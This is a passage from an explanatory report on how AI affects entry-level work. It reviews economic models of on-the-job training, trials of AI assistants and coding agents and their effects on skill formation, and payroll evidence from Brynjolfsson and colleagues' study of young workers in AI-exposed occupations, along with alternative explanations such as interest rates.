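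The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable. If an occupation grows from 100 people to 110 while firms cut juniors from 30 to 20, demand has been strong enough to create jobs overall, but a third of the entry-level jobs have gone.

Software is a good place to look for a strong response, since people seem to want endless amounts of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The number of saved changes to code rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% with the addition of interactive agents and by 180% with the addition of agents that work on their own. But the paper found that the 180% increase in saved changes corresponded to increases of only 50% in the number of projects and 30% further along the path to finished software, because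 people still have to do much of the work in between. It also found moderately more new apps but no rise in total app use. This is some evidence against a large *e*, although customers may need several years to find uses for cheaper software.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Beginners bring mostly codified knowledge to a job, which is written down and can be learned from textbooks and procedures. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A newly qualified lawyer knows contract law, while a partner also knows which clauses a particular client will fight over and when to stop arguing.

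Language models learn from text, so they should be best at codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. A law firm partner gains from AI because someone still has to decide what a contract should achieve and notice what is wrong with the draft. On this argument, AI replaces beginners and helps their bosses, even where official statistics put both in the same occupation.

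Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough test of this with their payroll data. They scored each occupation's reliance on codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and on tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. However, the codified-knowledge score is hard to separate from education itself, and the result for beginners loses statistical significance once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. The result for experienced workers still holds. The evidence is therefore weakest on young people, and they call the exercise suggestive.

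AI can also learn some tacit knowledge if experienced workers leave a record of what they do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes an assistant for customer-support staff whose developers trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the best performers. It learned habits that nobody had managed to turn into rules, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer. A tool like this passes experienced workers' knowledge on to beginners, but it also makes the experienced workers easier to do without.

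### Who trains the next experts

Most people acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers have a good reason not to pay for training in general skills, because the people they train may leave for a rival that paid nothing. Firms get round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics notes in *The AI Becker problem*, on the blog Silicon Continent, that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contract for next to nothing, that work no longer pays for the associate's training.

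Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this mathematically as two opposing effects. AI raises the floor, which is how much a junior must know to be useful to the firm, so juniors have less work to offer in exchange for training. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help, and that would make training more valuable.

They compare the two with an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72, unrelated to the elasticity above), training in the model is always at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the training period gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career unviable.

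Euler's number appears because the firm chooses how long training lasts. In a simplified version, a trainee works unpaid until fully trained but can leave at any point and earn whatever they can already produce. The firm loses the trainee if it teaches everything in the first month, but gets very little work in the early years if it spreads the teaching over 30. If an expert produces *X* a year, training lasts *T* years and both sides discount the future at a rate *r*, the most the trainee can produce at the start without leaving is *X* times *e* to the power −*rT*. The trainee's output then grows at the rate *r*, so the work is worth *T* times that starting output to the firm in today's money. This value is greatest when *T* equals 1/*r*, which means the trainee starts at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of an expert's output.

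At a discount rate of 20% a year, the best training period is five years. AI that can produce 30% of an expert's output changes nothing, because the trainee starts above that level. When AI reaches 50%, the trainee has to start at that level to be useful, training shrinks to about three and a half years, and the firm's return falls by 6%. At 80%, training lasts about 13 months and the return is half what it was. A firm could therefore keep hiring juniors almost as usual through years of progress in AI and then stop rather abruptly.

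That remains theoretical until somebody measures the ratio for real occupations, and a law firm would find it hard to say how much a novice who barely outperforms AI produces. Rayo suggests several ways to preserve training, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees could agree to accept lower pay for longer after their training, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could bring students to a level where they are worth more than AI from their first day at work. The last option seems best, but universities would have to teach what people have so far learned at work, and keep doing so as AI improved.

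The number of entry-level jobs may be the wrong thing to watch. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which the economy could lose expertise even if every novice still found a job. Each novice works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Novices all want to learn from the best, but they can offer only their labour in return, because they have no savings, cannot borrow against future skill and cannot accept a wage below zero.

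Suppose a brilliant surgeon needs five assistants and an average surgeon has none. Automation lets the brilliant surgeon manage with three, and the other two go to work for the average surgeon. All five still have jobs, and more patients get operations, so output rises at once. But only the three who learn from the brilliant surgeon become brilliant themselves. A generation later there are three brilliant surgeons instead of five, and they in turn train fewer people, so growth slows.

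Ide also describes how automation could have the opposite effect. If it saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can take on more projects and work with more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though it consists mostly of employment trends and a few press reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

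Both models assume that people learn a trade by doing its routine work. Some of that work surely teaches very little. A junior who formats slides in exchange for training may not be getting any, and would learn more if AI did the slides and a partner used the time to explain the case. An extension of Ide's model allows for tasks with no learning value. Firms could also use AI as a teacher, and whether that works is a question for experiments.

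### Trials of the first AI assistants

The optimistic case relies heavily on the customer-support study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support agents at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. The company gave 1,636 of them an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies and links to documents. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The company assigned access at random only in a small pilot, but because training sessions were limited, agents on the same team started at different times, which let the researchers compare them.

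With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not improve significantly, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

The beginners also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely improved more. Breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they are some of the only evidence from a real workplace that using AI can make people better at their job even when they aren't using it.

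Early trials with writers and programmers mostly found that AI helped less skilled or less experienced people more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that Noy and Zhang gave people ChatGPT for professional writing tasks in 2023 and found large time savings, concentrated among the less skilled. Also in 2023, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, finished 55.8% faster, and less experienced participants gained more, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

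In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers' everyday work rather than a single exercise. They combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave a code-completion assistant to a random subset of its developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

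One trial involving the people Altman is most hopeful about found the opposite. When Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4, those already doing well improved their results and the weaker ones did worse, as Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a specific question, but an owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to ignore, and a person starting a first business may be bad at both.

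These trials are outdated as a guide to what AI can do. They tested tools that suggested the next sentence or line of code, and a person had to do the rest.

### Trials with agents

Theory suggests that agents could reverse the pattern. In earlier work, Ide and Eduard Talamàs found that AI that needs a person to operate it mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that works autonomously mostly benefits the most knowledgeable. An assistant gives novices answers that experts already had, but an agent does the work itself, so the people who gain most are those who can give it a sensible goal and spot when it has gone wrong.

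Data from Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI, offer some support for this. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organisations merged new code into their shared projects 39% more often after Cursor introduced its agent. For each standard deviation of experience, developers accepted about 6% more of the agent's code, according to a summary by Plushcap. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent to plan or explain before it wrote anything, LeadDev reports. They may accept more code because they ask for the right thing, or because they can check it quickly. But an acceptance rate is only indirect evidence of who gains, and Sarkar did not assign the agent at random.

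The best-known experiment with experienced programmers has become difficult to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, lets open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second study that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

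The true gain is probably larger, because the developers who benefit most have stopped taking part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part. METR considers the new data very weak evidence on the size of the gain. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI's effect in late 2026.

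Experience in a trade is different from experience with agents, though. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company worked on programming tasks with and without an agent on two separate days. With the agent, they did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce better solutions. A major reason was their inexperience with agents, and by the second day the agent users had caught up somewhat on the quality and readability of their code. If skill with agents takes practice, Altman could be right that young people who already use AI for everything have an advantage, but the trial did not compare age groups.

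The most revealing trial on beginners is reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. As in earlier trials, one group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The researchers then tested how well all the students understood their own code and asked them to add features without the agent.

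Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. The novices in this group submitted code as accurate as the stronger programmers' code. But agent users understood their own code much less well, and novices understood it least. When agent users had to extend the game, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, apparently because they started with better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the difference in starting code, the agent users did worse.

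Both groups used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. A better agent would probably produce better code, but there is no obvious reason why students who wrote even less of the code would understand it better.

### Whether people learn while AI helps them

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the experiments on learning. AI reliably improves people's work while they have it, but its effect on what they can do afterwards without it ranges from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The difference seems to depend on how much of the thinking they did themselves.

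| Participants | What the AI did | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school mathematics students | Answered questions freely | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Another group in the same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| 52 programmers learning a new tool | Answered questions or wrote the code | 50% on a quiz, against 67% without AI |
| 1,222 people across several trials | Gave solutions or hints on request | Worse by about 0.42 standard deviations |
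| 211 people in a supervised study session | Helped with studying | Better by 0.27 standard deviations |
| 968 people practising empathetic conversation | Assessed and guided their attempts | Better by 0.98 standard deviations |

Shen and Tamkin's trial with 52 programmers is closest to learning on the job. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that they had not used before, and half of them could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. It scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. People whose job is to check what AI writes need this skill most.

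Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. People who had it write the code finished quickest, in under 20 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took about 24 minutes and scored 86%. The questions may not explain the higher scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, the groups were tiny, and curious people may do well on quizzes whatever tools they have. Participants were new to Trio, but most had at least four years' coding experience, so a real beginner might fare worse.

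The main counterexample is Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), in which supervisors watched 211 students study with or without AI and then take a test without it. Those who had studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a middling student from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 39th. A smaller gain remained a week later. The effect falls to as little as 0.15 when the analysis leaves out students who broke the rules. Students who asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

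All these people knew they were there to learn or perform for about an hour. The temptation to let AI do the work may be stronger over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI during practice improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests where AI is banned. The elite users may have used AI to practise more instead of less, or they may be people who improve under any conditions.

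When deadlines are tight, junior employees and their managers both have strong reason to let the AI do the task. Employers could design the work differently, for instance by having the junior attempt a task first and the AI criticise the attempt. The mathematics trial suggests that this kind of change is easy to make, because the harmful and harmless versions of the AI used the same model with different instructions. But the benefit comes later and, as in the training problem Becker described, may go to another employer.

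### From productivity to hiring

Even the studies with the best results for novices measured people who already had a job or a place in the experiment. An employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more person would add, and that amount can fall even as the person's measured productivity rises.

A support desk might receive 100 requests a day, of which a novice resolves 60 alone and 80 with AI. An experiment would show a productivity gain of a third. But if the AI alone can resolve 70, hiring the novice adds only 10 resolved requests, down from 60 before AI. The manager then has much less reason to hire novices, even though AI makes them more productive.

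The GPT-3 assistant of 2020 could not have done the agents' work alone. Agents followed only 38% of its suggestions, and it often offered none. The work still required a human, so a novice who became more productive was better value for the employer. These results become less relevant to hiring as AI can complete more work by itself.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their data did not include wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. They suggest that if novices perform better, firms might hire more of them or try to build AI that replaces the workers altogether.

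AI could plausibly help beginners get hired. If two months on the job with AI are worth six months without it, experience is less valuable and training is cheaper, so a firm could choose a graduate over a veteran who expects higher pay. Contact centres spend an estimated $10,000 to $20,000 replacing each American agent who leaves, so faster training would save them money.

But AI also made new agents in the study less likely to quit. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, so a centre with 100 desks has to hire about 60 people annually to stay the same size. If AI made staff happier as well as more productive, and only 45 left each year, the centre would have 15 fewer openings for newcomers without cutting any jobs.

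Employers may also find it harder to recognise a good beginner. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, background knowledge predicted how well students did with the limited chatbot but not with the agent, because nearly everyone with the agent scored highly. A firm that lets applicants use an agent in its coding test could likewise struggle to tell them apart, and may well ask for two years' experience instead.

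## Payroll records for young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Only employment records can show whether firms hire more or fewer beginners when AI makes beginners more productive, an effect that experiments can measure. The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen released in August 2025 and last revised in August 2026. The title compares young workers, who may be the first to feel the effects of AI, to the canaries that coal miners took underground because gas overcame the birds first.

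In their revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But they find that employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of other young workers, and that the gap has widened since 2025. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is linked to the use of AI to automate work. Base pay has barely changed.

### The payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for American companies that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so the totals do not change just because a company joins or leaves ADP. They count full-time employees under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

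A big advantage of the payroll records is the sample size. The November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's monthly household survey covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular kinds of job.

ADP assigns more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupations, and the researchers rank those occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Each exposure quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, not a fifth of the workers. The employment shares below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that updates the study's main results every month using a similar sample.

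| Exposure quintile | Common occupations | Share of workers, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Warehouse labourers, cleaners, plumbers | 6.4% |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, cooks, cashiers, electricians | 13.7% |
| 3 | Registered nurses, shop assistants, truck drivers | 13.9% |
| 4 | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers | 38.3% |

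Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile, and few of them seem at risk of losing their jobs to AI.

Compared with the American economy, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also leaves out every company founded since January 2021, so it can't be used to test Altman's prediction of a boom in small businesses. Firms that survive for five and a half years also tend to be growing. Employment in the sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national increase of 3.1%. Differences between groups of workers in the sample are therefore more reliable than the growth of any one group.

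### How a 19% gap fits with a 2% fall

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4% over the period, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. This is at most a mild slowdown, and it supports Altman's view that there has been no jobs apocalypse so far.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40. Within the youngest group, employment fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81).

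The total fell by only 2% despite the 19% shortfall because gains in the less exposed occupations offset most of the losses in the more exposed ones. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 worked in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations.

| Per 100 workers aged 22 to 25 | More exposed (quintiles 4 and 5) | Less exposed (quintiles 1 to 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57 | 43 | 100 |
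| Change | −11% | +10% | −2% |
| June 2026 | 51 | 47 | 98 |
| June 2026 if both had grown by 10% | 63 | 47 | 110 |

The more exposed occupations thus have 12 fewer workers than if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. About half of that gap is jobs lost since 2022, and the rest is jobs that were never added. The last row is only a benchmark, because the less exposed occupations might have grown more slowly if the more exposed ones had kept hiring.

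The decline is broad but not universal. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60% in the least exposed. Software developers are the usual example of the decline, and by September 2025 employment of those aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Employment of young customer service representatives has also fallen, while employment of older people in both occupations has grown. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

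The job market for software developers was already weak, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. But the gap among young workers hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations.

### Older workers in the same occupations

If customers were just buying less software or accounting, workers of all ages in those occupations should suffer. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison for each age group. They calculate the percentage change in employment in each of more than 600 occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, then compare the average for each exposure quintile with that for the least exposed one, giving larger occupations more weight. They use a smaller set of firms here, with records going back to 2018.

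| Age | Growth in quintile 4 minus growth in quintile 1 | Growth in quintile 5 minus growth in quintile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 points | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −6.4 points | −4.8 points |
| 31–34 | −4.5 points | −1.4 points |
| 35–40 | +0.3 points | +0.1 points |
| 41–49 | +6.5 points | +3.1 points |
| 50 and over | +1.5 points | −0.9 points |

The −17.9 figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the gap for the youngest group is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figure is the difference in percentage points between the most and least exposed quintiles. The 19% shortfall is a separate measure, a ratio that covers all five quintiles.

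The claim that experienced workers show no comparable gap best fits people over 35. Workers aged 26 to 30 show a similar but smaller gap. In the larger set of firms followed since 2021, growth for this group was 7.4 points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, a statistically significant difference.

This age pattern fits poorly with Altman's claim that young people adapt best. If employers mainly wanted people who take quickly to AI, employment in the occupations where AI is most useful should have held up best among the young, but it has held up worst. Young people may still adapt faster once they have a job, but payroll records don't measure that. The pattern also does not prove that AI is responsible, because a general hiring freeze would hurt beginners most too.

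### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment in a group can fall because more people leave or because fewer join. Economists call all departures, including layoffs and resignations, separations. The study counts a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who was not on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. It then divides each 12-month total by the number of workers a year earlier.

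Separation rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. For young workers, they fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. If firms were replacing young staff with AI on a large scale, separations in exposed occupations should have risen, or at least fallen less. Hiring rates have also fallen in every group, but for young workers they have fallen further in exposed occupations, and that difference emerged after 2022.

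Reduced hiring can shrink this age group quickly because its members keep turning 26. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, of whom 25 turn 26 each year and another 30 leave. It must hire 55 young people a year to keep the number at 100. If only 27 leave the next year but the firm hires just 45, it ends the year with 93 young workers, a 7% fall even though fewer left.

A firm's number of young workers can also fall without any decision to do without them. When fewer people resign, the firm has fewer vacancies to fill, while its existing young workers age out of the group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a general slowdown in hiring could have this effect, particularly in exposed occupations, where more people start at 22 or later because they need a degree first. They think the slowdown does not fully explain their results, because they find a similar gap in jobs that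 do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The finding means that young people face the most risk when looking for their first job. Young workers already in an exposed occupation are no more likely to leave it than before, whether by choice or not, but those trying to enter it face fewer openings. Most of the change will therefore not show up in news about layoffs.

Some evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment claims in California, which found suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

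### Little change in base pay

The study finds little sign that employers are offering beginners less money, which they might do if they wanted to hire fewer. After inflation, trends in annual base pay differ little by age or by exposure to AI.

Average pay can be misleading because a firm that stops hiring beginners keeps a larger proportion of longer-serving, better-paid staff, which raises its average even if nobody gets a rise. The researchers therefore look separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay has grown more slowly in exposed occupations, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure. The pay differences in both groups are small compared with a gap of about 20 percentage points in employment.

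One reason may be that employers are reluctant to cut pay, so they adjust hiring first. Another is that AI may be raising pay in some jobs and lowering it in others. The records also cover only base salary, leaving out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and shares, which are often large in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. For example, a halving of a technology company's share awards to new graduates would not appear in the study.

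Young software developers are a slight exception. For a time after ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. The faster growth isn't necessarily good news, because average pay also rises when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid developers.

These results offer little support for the idea that AI is already making beginners much more valuable to employers. If it were, competition to hire them should have raised starting pay in exposed occupations, unless employers have so far kept the gains.

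### Automating and complementary use

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so the researchers also use data on what people ask it to do. The Anthropic Economic Index links several million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to tasks in each occupation. It counts a conversation as automating if the user hands Claude a complete task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages until a program works. A conversation counts as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check finished work.

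The declines are larger in occupations where people make more use of Claude to automate work. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (the typical distance of an occupation from the average) of automating use, after allowing for complementary use and overall use of Claude. The gap shrinks steadily with age, to 4 points at 26 to 30 and less than 1 point from 41 onwards. Newer data from the index, running to April 2026, produce similar results.

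Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, and it is harder to explain by a general slump than their main finding is. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young accountants more just because people tend to give Claude whole accounting tasks.

Complementary use has done less for beginners than the study's summary may suggest. For workers over 40, employment growth is 1 to 2 points higher for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's complementary use. For those aged 22 to 25, the estimate is slightly positive in the older data and slightly negative in the newer data, and neither differs reliably from zero. Complementary use may not harm beginners, but the study provides no good evidence that it helps them get hired.

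The measure is also rather crude. Claude classifies the conversations, and nobody knows whether a person asking about bookkeeping is a bookkeeper, a student or a shop owner. A programmer who spends an hour going back and forth over an error counts as automating, though the programmer is still doing some of the work. Most importantly, the index covers how people use Claude, and employers may respond quite differently from what those conversations suggest.

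A comparison between states suggests something similar. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states that use it least. By region, the decline ranged from 21% in the West to 7% in the South. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between kinds of use, because the states that use AI most may also be those where technology companies have cut back most.

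### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

The study's headline figure was 13% in 2025, then rose to 16% and 19% in less than a year. The first two figures come from a different method than the third, so the six-point difference doesn't measure how much the gap has grown.

| Version | Data up to | Headline figure | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Not given |
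| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 19% |

The earlier figures came from a statistical model that compared workers inside the same firm. If a company cut every kind of job by a tenth, none of that cut would count as an effect of exposure. The model would show an effect only if the company cut its exposed young workers by a larger share than its other young workers. The 19% figure was calculated without a model or any adjustment for company-wide cuts. On this simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months.

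The older method no longer gives such a clear result. With the same rules for choosing firms as in August 2025, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile has shrunk by more than half, to about 5%, and is not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile has held up, at about 12%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues openly report this instability and attribute it to improvements in their data processing. The 19% is therefore not a reliable figure for the gap that remains after accounting for what happened to each firm.

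One improvement deals with the roughly 30% of records that lack a job title. The researchers now fill in a missing occupation from the same worker's earlier or later records. With these additions, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its November 2022 level, compared with 8% without them. The researchers conclude that this choice does not drive their findings, which is fair for the direction of the change, but the choice considerably affects the size. It also makes the 6% fall in the most exposed occupations that they reported in November 2025 a poor baseline for measuring how much further employment has fallen.

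### What the study does not claim

The summary line of Lichtenberg's *'It's not going away'* (2026), a Fortune article, describes the finding as "AI is eating entry-level work". Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious, calling their six facts descriptive and stating that they do not estimate how much of the gap AI has caused. They interpret the results as consistent with the hypothesis that generative AI has begun to affect entry-level employment, though other hypotheses may also fit the results.

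The researchers are cautious partly because of limits in the data. ADP removes firms' names, so they cannot check whether the companies that stopped hiring beginners are the ones that adopted AI. They also report that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They make no prediction and say they do not know whether the trends will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

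Other researchers cannot examine the individual payroll records, but they can download results by occupation. ADP supplied the data and helps fund the Stanford lab. It may review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information.

### Figures since June 2026

Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produces the dashboard as one of its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), so the dashboard is an update of the study and not an independent check on it. The lab replaces the dashboard's sample every month with firms that have five years of records, so the figures may not match the paper's exactly.

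In July 2026, the latest month with published headline figures, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, according to *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly summary by ADP's chief economist, Richardson. Their employment had been down from a year earlier for 34 months in a row, starting in October 2023. Employment of workers the same age in the least exposed jobs was flat.

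| Change over the year | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25, high exposure | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25, least exposed | Flat | Flat |
| Aged 26 to 30, high exposure | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| Aged 26 to 30, least exposed | +0.9% | +1.8% |

Richardson's June figures show a 4.3% fall for the youngest workers, so the decline may be slowing, but one month is not enough to tell. Even a slower decline widens the gap when the comparison group is flat. The dashboard's October 2026 update describes the declines as deepening and reports faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

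The flat figure for the least exposed jobs matters as much as the fall. Much of the 19% shortfall arose because young workers were finding more jobs in less exposed occupations. If that growth has stopped, any further widening will mean that exposed occupations are losing jobs, and young people who cannot enter them will have fewer alternatives.

The length of the decline is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because the early part probably has other causes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

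The October update also compares women and men aged 22 to 25. About 65% of the women in the sample work in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations, compared with about 51% of the men. Over the past year, young women's employment fell by 5.4% in the most exposed quintile and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Young men's employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. The gap associated with exposure was 1.8 percentage points for women and 4.2 for men, so most of the recent fall in young women's employment seems to have a cause other than exposure.

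## Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

Between 2020 and 2023, American employers went through a pandemic, a move to remote work, a hiring boom and the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades. All of these affected office jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI. The 19% shortfall in the payroll data could therefore have several causes, and some economists think AI is a minor one or not a cause.

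### What the statistical controls show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by adding controls to their comparison of occupations. For example, they control for remote work by comparing occupations with similar amounts of it. If remote work had caused the whole gap, exposed and less exposed occupations with equal amounts of remote work would have grown at the same rate, and the estimated gap would fall to about zero.

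| Control | Most exposed quintile minus least exposed, ages 22–25 | Standard error | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 | Yes |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 points | 4.1 | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 | Yes |
| College share | −9.1 points | 5.3 | Only at the lenient 10% level |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 | No |

The true value probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate. With all three controls, that range runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed occupations, so the gap could be zero or as large as the original estimate. Controlling for the share of workers with a college degree accounts for almost all of the reduction in the estimated gap.

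Controlling for another possible cause works only if it is measured well. If a study measures exposure to interest rates poorly, adding that control will leave the estimated effect of AI unchanged even if interest rates were the real cause.

### Higher interest rates

When borrowing becomes more expensive, firms put off expanding and usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) shows that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to the job-postings data can check the dates.

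They also doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August.

They attribute the age pattern to young workers aging out of their group. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, while every older group would stay the same size. A freeze that applies to all ages would therefore appear to affect only young workers. In support, Iscenko and Curto Millet find that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

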